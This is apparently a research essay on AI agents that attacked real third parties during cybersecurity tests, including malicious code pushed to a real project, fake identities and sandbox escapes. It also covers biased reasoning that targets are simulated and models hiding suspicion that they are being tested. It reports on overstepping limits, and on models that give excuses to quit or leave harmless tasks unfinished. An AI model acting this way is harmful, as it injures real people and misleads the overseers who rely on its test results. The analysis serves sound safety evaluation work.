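Järviniemi and colleagues tested seven models on a reconstruction of the AISI incident. They compacted the transcript into a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit malicious code to a stranger's software project. They then added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In one set of runs, each model continued the task with simulated tools. In another, they asked each model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

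With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model could evidently draw the right conclusion from the summary, so its prior wasn't too strong for the evidence to overcome. But it didn't apply that conclusion while working, perhaps partly because it seldom considered the matter unless someone raised it. Across the models that attacked, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

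Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never attacked, but this may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment.

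The same study contains some of the best evidence for biased reading. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project had a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

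Every invalid justification favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Careless reasoning would presumably produce some mistakes in the other direction. The researchers may have found none because so many of the answers they examined argued for simulation. The test surroundings were in fact simulated, so a model could also reach the right answer for bad reasons.

In October, Anthropic published its own replays of the AISI incident, which suggest that warnings about real people influence Mythos 5 more before it starts an attack than after. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the agent started the attack in 83% of replays with its original notes, but in 13% when researchers edited the notes beforehand to warn that it could harm real people. Once an attack was under way, the agent stopped on its own in 2% of replays,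 and in 5% when it had explicit evidence that the developers were real.

AISI's 16 additions may have had so little effect because they came when the agent was about to submit its code. The edits also differed in content, so timing may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic attributes the resistance to momentum. It found a similar effect in the September incidents, where reminders about scope worked less well if the agent had taken a few more turns since reading them.

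Replaying one transcript with several models keeps the evidence the same and changes only the model. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports a rate of 0% to 13% for three other models in the October test, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. The September replays gave a less consistent ranking. Opus 5 always declined to continue at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its package, but almost never declined when the internal model was about to attack its neighbours. A model's caution in one situation therefore doesn't reliably predict its caution in another.

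In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 simulated tasks in which a model could do something its users wouldn't want, such as hiding a message. They varied 12 features of each task independently and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. The study measures behaviour and doesn't measure belief in simulation, but its methods would improve the tests above.

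They estimated how much each feature multiplied the odds of unwanted behaviour:

odds = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b sets the starting level for a given model and task, and each c is the effect of one feature. Effects are measured in odds because equal changes in percentage points can be unequal changes in odds. A rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by 5.2, while a rise from 50% to 54% multiplies them by only 1.2. The October warning before the attack divided the odds of starting it by about 33, and the evidence during the attack multiplied the odds of stopping by about 2.6.

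The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, making that goal conflict with its users' goals, explicitly discouraging misbehaviour, and telling the model to act independently or to consult people. Telling the model that its reasoning was private or visible had a smaller effect. This is some reason not to put too much weight on Mythos 5's greater candour in private notes, although the two experiments measured different things.

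*Propensity Inference* also warns about *circular analysis*. If researchers adjust a test until a model misbehaves, almost any further change is likely to reduce the misbehaviour, because they started from an unusually bad case. The incident transcripts carry a similar risk, since investigators picked them for what happened in them. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by adjusting their tasks on randomly chosen versions and models. Anyone testing simulation belief could similarly choose points at random from many transcripts, including uneventful ones.

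### Which explanation fits which agent

The internal research model's behaviour mostly fits a strong prior combined with a biased reading of the evidence. It backed off whenever its reasoning began with a statement that the target was real, and it never attacked when the evidence was unambiguous. But it was more inclined than new instances to interpret the mixed evidence from its original run as pointing to a simulation. When Anthropic asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, it answered no in 225 of 300 replies. In 210 of those 225 cases it continued anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated.

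A strong prior explains much less of Mythos 5's behaviour. The agent acknowledged possible harm early in its run and stopped doing so as evidence grew that the setting was real. A correct reasoner would be expected to do the opposite, whatever its prior. Biased reading of the evidence can account for that change, but not for the edited transcripts, in which the agent wrote that its target might be real and carried on just as often.

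The agent's actions depended little on whether PyPI was real, at least while any doubt remained. Even a 5% chance that it was real would have been enough reason not to publish the package.

The agent wasn't completely indifferent, because an unambiguous notice stopped the original plan. In a separate simulated exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, but it never wrote in those harmful runs that both the systems and the people were real. This could mean that the agent needed some reason to think its victims were fake and accepted a weak one. However, the agent was right that this exercise was a simulation, so it may just have recognized it as one.

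None of the three explanations fits Opus 4.7 well, because it had correctly concluded that the company was real but misjudged what it was permitted to do. A weaker prior belief that it was in a simulation would not have helped, but a banner forbidding access usually did.

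## Correcting agents that assume they are in a simulation

An agent that can't tell whether its target is real can still work out whether to attack it. Suppose an attack gains b if the target is simulated and does harm h if it is real, while stopping gains and costs nothing. If p is the probability that the target is real, attacking makes sense only if (1 − p)b is greater than ph, which means

p < b ÷ (b + h)

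If the harm is 100 times the gain, the limit is the 1 in 101 given earlier, or about 1%. Mythos 5 gave 5% when Anthropic questioned it, which is well over this limit. At 5%, an attack has an expected value of 0.95b − 5b, a loss of about 4b. The result doesn't depend much on the choice of 100, since an agent that gives 5% should stop unless the harm is less than 19 times the gain.

The agent may attack only if the odds of a simulation are better than h to b, here 100 to 1. The imaginary agent that started at 999 to 1 needed two convincing web pages to conclude that the internet was probably real, but one page would have lowered the odds to about 10 to 1, which is far too low for an attack. So even an agent that reasonably thinks it is probably in a simulation may be wrong to act on that belief.

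When Mythos 5 gave its 5% estimate, it was registering a throwaway account, and it said it would abort if it met an identity check that looked genuine. Registering an account does little harm even on the real internet, so that step might pass the test by itself, but it fails as part of a plan to publish a malicious package. An agent that judges each step separately can get far into a harmful plan before reaching a step it has to refuse.

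A more serious weakness is that the agent supplies p itself. When challenged, Mythos 5 lowered its estimate from 5% to between 1% and 2%, and another such revision would have put it under the limit. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, has a rule that depends less on the estimate. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the rule, which is that when a model suspects a test, it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real".

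### Would this halt legitimate tests?

One objection is that good tests are realistic. If a careful agent can therefore seldom be 99% sure it is in a simulation, it will keep abandoning legitimate exercises, and evaluators will never learn what it can do.

An agent can attack the target named in its task without knowing whether that machine is real, as long as the evaluators own it or have its owner's permission. The danger comes from attacks on anything else. In its first search, Anthropic covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the agent could have reached the internet, and found six runs in which the agent broke into real systems. Halting every test would have lost more than 20,000 tests for each attack prevented, a bad trade even if preventing one attack were worth losing 100 tests. Halting an agent only when it was about to attack something outside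 its task would presumably have lost far fewer.

Correcting agents in this way would still have a drawback, since they might leave more harmless tasks unfinished. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models as controllers of a robot arm in laboratory and kitchen tasks. Each task had a hazardous and a harmless version, so that the study could count both dangerous actions and needless refusals. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were the safest models, but when they controlled a simulated robot they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished, compared with 9% to 12% for the others. Caution doesn't explain all of these failures, since 37% of the unfinished harmless tasks followed a failed robot command. If a serious harm is 100 times as bad as an unfinished task, leaving a fifth of harmless tasks undone is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one such harm in every 500 tasks.

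Asking someone is often better than stopping or attacking. If c is the value lost by asking, and the answer is always true, asking is better than attacking when c is less than ph, and better than stopping when c is less than (1 − p)b. When p is 5% and h is 100 times b, the agent should ask unless c is more than 95% of b, the value of the exercise. In the incidents, however, the agents worked for hours with nobody to answer them.

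### Saying what is in scope

The prompts in Anthropic's incidents contained a false claim about the network and did not specify which systems the agents could attack. Anthropic now asks outside testers to list the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to phrase the boundaries as instructions. For example, "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access" because it gives an agent no reason to think that whatever it reaches is simulated, and it still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network.

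Anthropic tested how well such instructions work by replaying the Mythos 5 run from points close to its harmful actions. It inserted a message telling the agent that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that it should leave all others alone.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the agent stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| Immediately before the action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
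| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |

The figures are all multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 replays per position. If so, the differences among the last three rows could easily be due to chance, but the fall from 90% is too large to be explained that way. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

A reminder that loses more than half its effect within three turns is a weak safeguard for a run of more than 1,800 actions. Testers could repeat it whenever the agent is about to contact a new system, so that the agent reads it shortly before the decisions that matter. The experiment doesn't show how well a scope statement in the original prompt would have worked, because the agent would have read that statement before committing to a plan.

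Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provide some discouraging evidence on that point. Some of its prompts mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, so the agent could not both obey the prompt and solve the task. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with such a prompt. Scope statements therefore need to leave the agent a way to complete the task, and Anthropic also asks testers to confirm beforehand that every challenge is solvable.

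### A way to give up

Even a solvable task can break during a run, as the internal research model's did. Anthropic replayed that run with an added instruction that let the model end it with a certain command, without penalty, if the model believed a fault in its environment had made the task impossible and gave a valid reason.

When replays started just as the model found its target dead, it gave up within four turns every time. When they started later, while it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. By then it had found somewhere else to look, so the task may no longer have seemed impossible. The exit seems to work best before the agent has thought of an alternative.

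The exit has to work, too, which the abort command given to the early version of Opus 4.6 did not.

The same remedy would probably have helped Mythos 5 or Opus 4.7 less. Neither model's target had visibly failed, and Anthropic thinks Mythos 5's plan may even have been the intended solution. Making it easy to quit can also lead an agent to abandon work that is hard but possible. Anthropic found a mild form of biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes. In nearly a fifth of those, the model had invented an excuse to give up, so requiring a valid reason for quitting helps only if someone checks it.

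### Signals that a system is real

Clear signals that a situation is real have had mixed results. In the edited transcripts, an explicit notice stopped Mythos 5 from carrying out its original plan, but weaker signals hardly changed what it did.

The owner of an ordinary website has no reason to announce that it isn't a replica, and test operators can't add such a notice to systems they don't know the agent will find. But the operators can label everything they built. If the prompt lists the addresses of all permitted machines, the agent can treat any other machine as forbidden without first deciding whether it is real. This would have suited Opus 4.7 especially well, since its mistake was about permission.

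### Training agents to stop

Developers have to add reminders and exits to every task, whereas training could change how the agent behaves without them. Anthropic adds a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary training task impossible, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The model learns that giving up is sometimes the right answer, which it rarely learns from ordinary training tasks.

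Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 from the same checkpoint, a copy of the model saved midway through reinforcement learning. One version, which was not the one released, got more of these exercises. Anthropic then ran the checkpoint and both versions through 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, and another model graded the results from 1 (best) to 10. The mean score was about 5.2 for the checkpoint, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with more exercises. Training therefore lowered the score about twice as much with the extra exercises.

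The exercises may not account for all of that difference. When Anthropic removed them from the released version, it also added a penalty for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. A model that learns to ask fewer questions may also stop asking when it has good reason to ask, for instance when it can't tell whose computer it has reached. Anthropic had also picked scenarios that elicited biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other released models, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to Mythos 5.

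At the time, Anthropic was unsure of the quality of the exercises and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It now doubts that they contributed much to laziness. The later models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 have mean scores of about 1.7 and 1.6 on the same scenarios. Anthropic wasn't tracking biased reasoning closely when it trained these models, so it probably didn't just train them to pass this test.

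However, a model's score for biased reasoning isn't enough to predict whether it will attack. Opus 4.6 was among the worst models on these scenarios, yet in a separate simulation of the incidents it did severe harm about a quarter as often as Mythos 5.

Repairing faulty training tasks may help with recklessness. If a task can be solved only by cheating, training rewards the model for cheating. Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month in April 2026, and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as being broken or open to cheating. It also trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating, then tested it in a simplified simulation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. This version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the eight released models never did. This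 is good evidence that rewarding cheating can make a model reckless, but much weaker evidence that this caused the incidents with Mythos 5, which was one of the eight released models.

### Judging whether a correction worked

An agent's reasoning can persuade a reviewer as well as the agent itself, so reading the agent's explanations is not enough to judge whether a correction has worked. Replaying an incident with a newer model is more informative, but the newer model starts partway through another model's attack. Anthropic therefore also built simulated replications in which each model starts from the beginning.

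In the main replication, a language model acting as auditor created a hacking exercise on an imitation internet. The agent could solve it only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the agent faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. In another set of scenarios, outside cybersecurity, the agents had programming work that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking the boundary of their sandbox.

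| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox during programming work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm much less often than Mythos 5, but they did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. This suggests a recovery from one unusually bad model rather than a steady improvement. Harm declined more clearly in the programming tasks. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates, partly because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour.

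Correction is harder because the agents were right to think they were in a simulation. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but assumed the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after saying the environment was a simulation. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and were less likely to do severe harm when they reached it.

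If an agent attacks only when it believes that it is in a simulation, its attack rate is

share of runs in which it believes this × share of those runs in which it attacks

Suppose two agents each conclude that they are in a simulation in 40% of simulated runs, and attack in 80% of those. Both then attack in 32% of simulated runs, close to the rates of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The first agent relies on flaws in the simulation and would mistake only 1% of real networks for simulated ones, so it would attack 0.8% of real networks. The second relies on its prior and would mistake 40% of real networks for simulated ones, so it would attack 32% of them. Evaluators can't distinguish these two agents with a simulated test, however many times they run it.

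To separate them, evaluators need to know what the agents say about real systems. The incident transcripts provide some evidence, since the systems in them were real. Anthropic stopped the transcripts just before a harmful step and asked several models whether the systems were real. In the two incidents where the original agents had believed they were in a simulation, Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that the systems were real in about 65% and 79% of its answers, and Mythos 5 in no more than about 22%. That is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.1 still failed to do so in a fifth to a third of its answers. It may do better in its own runs, because these transcripts already contained another model's arguments that the systems were simulated.

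Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even when the agent says it is in a simulation. This advice is sensible when the agent has bad reasons for its belief, because it could give the same reasons on a real network. The advice is less convincing when the agent has noticed a real flaw in the simulation. Evaluators should therefore check the agent's reasons as well as its conclusion.

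### When the agent suspects a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It differs from a simulation belief because a test can involve real systems. In AISI's test, for example, the agent accepted that GitHub was real but thought the developers it targeted there were part of the test.

Agents can recognise a test from many clues. Anthropic mentions messages that are supposedly from humans but read like the work of the language model that wrote them. In early versions of the robot study, models often suspected a test if they met a hazard straight away, so Alt put one or two ordinary chores before the hazard. The computer that runs the test can also leak information. When AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on AISI's research platform, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a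 timeline of some of the research there.

Models often leave such suspicions unstated. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. Anthropic's researchers found the suspicion by examining the model's internal activity. cheema compares later results from similar methods, which count the transcripts where awareness of a test appeared to influence a substantive choice. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

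We can't tell from these percentages whether the influence made the models safer or more dangerous. cheema complains that Anthropic has published little or nothing on the direction or size of the effect for Mythos 5.2, which leaves readers unsure how far to trust its safety tests.

The robot study provides some evidence that suspicion makes models more careful. Its hazardous tasks pair an innocent instruction with a danger in the scene, such as a request to mix two bottles that turn out to hold bleach and hydrochloric acid. Alt tested each model in six ways, from a question in a chat to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. The three open-weight models acted unsafely less often in episodes where they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, acted unsafely in 24% of episodes with suspicion and 39% of those without. Alt points out that if this holds generally, tests in simulation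 will underestimate how often robots act dangerously in real use.

But the comparison may exaggerate the effect of suspicion. Across the models whose reasoning Alt could read, suspicion appeared in 19% of episodes with a single answer and only 6% of those with step-by-step control. Unsafe actions were about half as common in the single-answer episodes (21% compared with 43%), so suspicion would be correlated with safer behaviour even if it had no influence on it. An obvious hazard could also make a model both suspect a test and refuse. Alt does not claim that awareness has a consistent effect, and describes one episode in which it didn't help. DeepSeek's model recognised that mixing the bottles would release chlorine gas and considered that refusing might be the correct response to the test. It then decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and mixed them.

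In the cyber incidents, thinking that something was part of a test also made agents less restrained. The effect may depend on what the agent thinks the test measures. If it thinks the test measures restraint, it has a reason to hold back, but if it thinks the test measures hacking skill, it has a reason to attack. The average effect across both kinds of suspicion could be close to zero even if each has a large effect, so researchers should record what kind of test a model suspects.

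### Two explanations for the newer models

On 23 October 2026, Anthropic and AISI (2026) each published an analysis of the incident in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. According to XenoSpectrum, both found that newer models behaved this way far less often. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, but AISI could not rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the evaluation. AISI had warned in earlier work that awareness of a test may change a model's behaviour and make the results less reliable.

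The best evidence for Anthropic's explanation is the comparison between the two versions of Mythos 5. They shared the first part of their training, and the version with more exercises in accepting failure reasoned with less bias. More evidence comes from Anthropic's own replication, in which Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attacked only when they said that they were in a simulation. Recognising the simulation seems to have made attacks more likely in that experiment, which makes it an unlikely cause of the improvement.

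AISI's doubt applies more strongly to its own tests. Opus 5.5, the only model that never attacked, was also more inclined to suspect an alignment test, and that suspicion gives a model a reason to behave well. Training may also have made Opus 5.5 safer, but we can't tell from its perfect record how much each factor contributed.

Evaluators could help settle this by repeating the experiment with messages written by people instead of language models, and without the other signs of an alignment test. If the newer models then attacked more often, it would suggest that suspicion had kept them from attacking before. If they still refused, and their internal activity showed no sign of suspicion, Anthropic's explanation would be much more likely.
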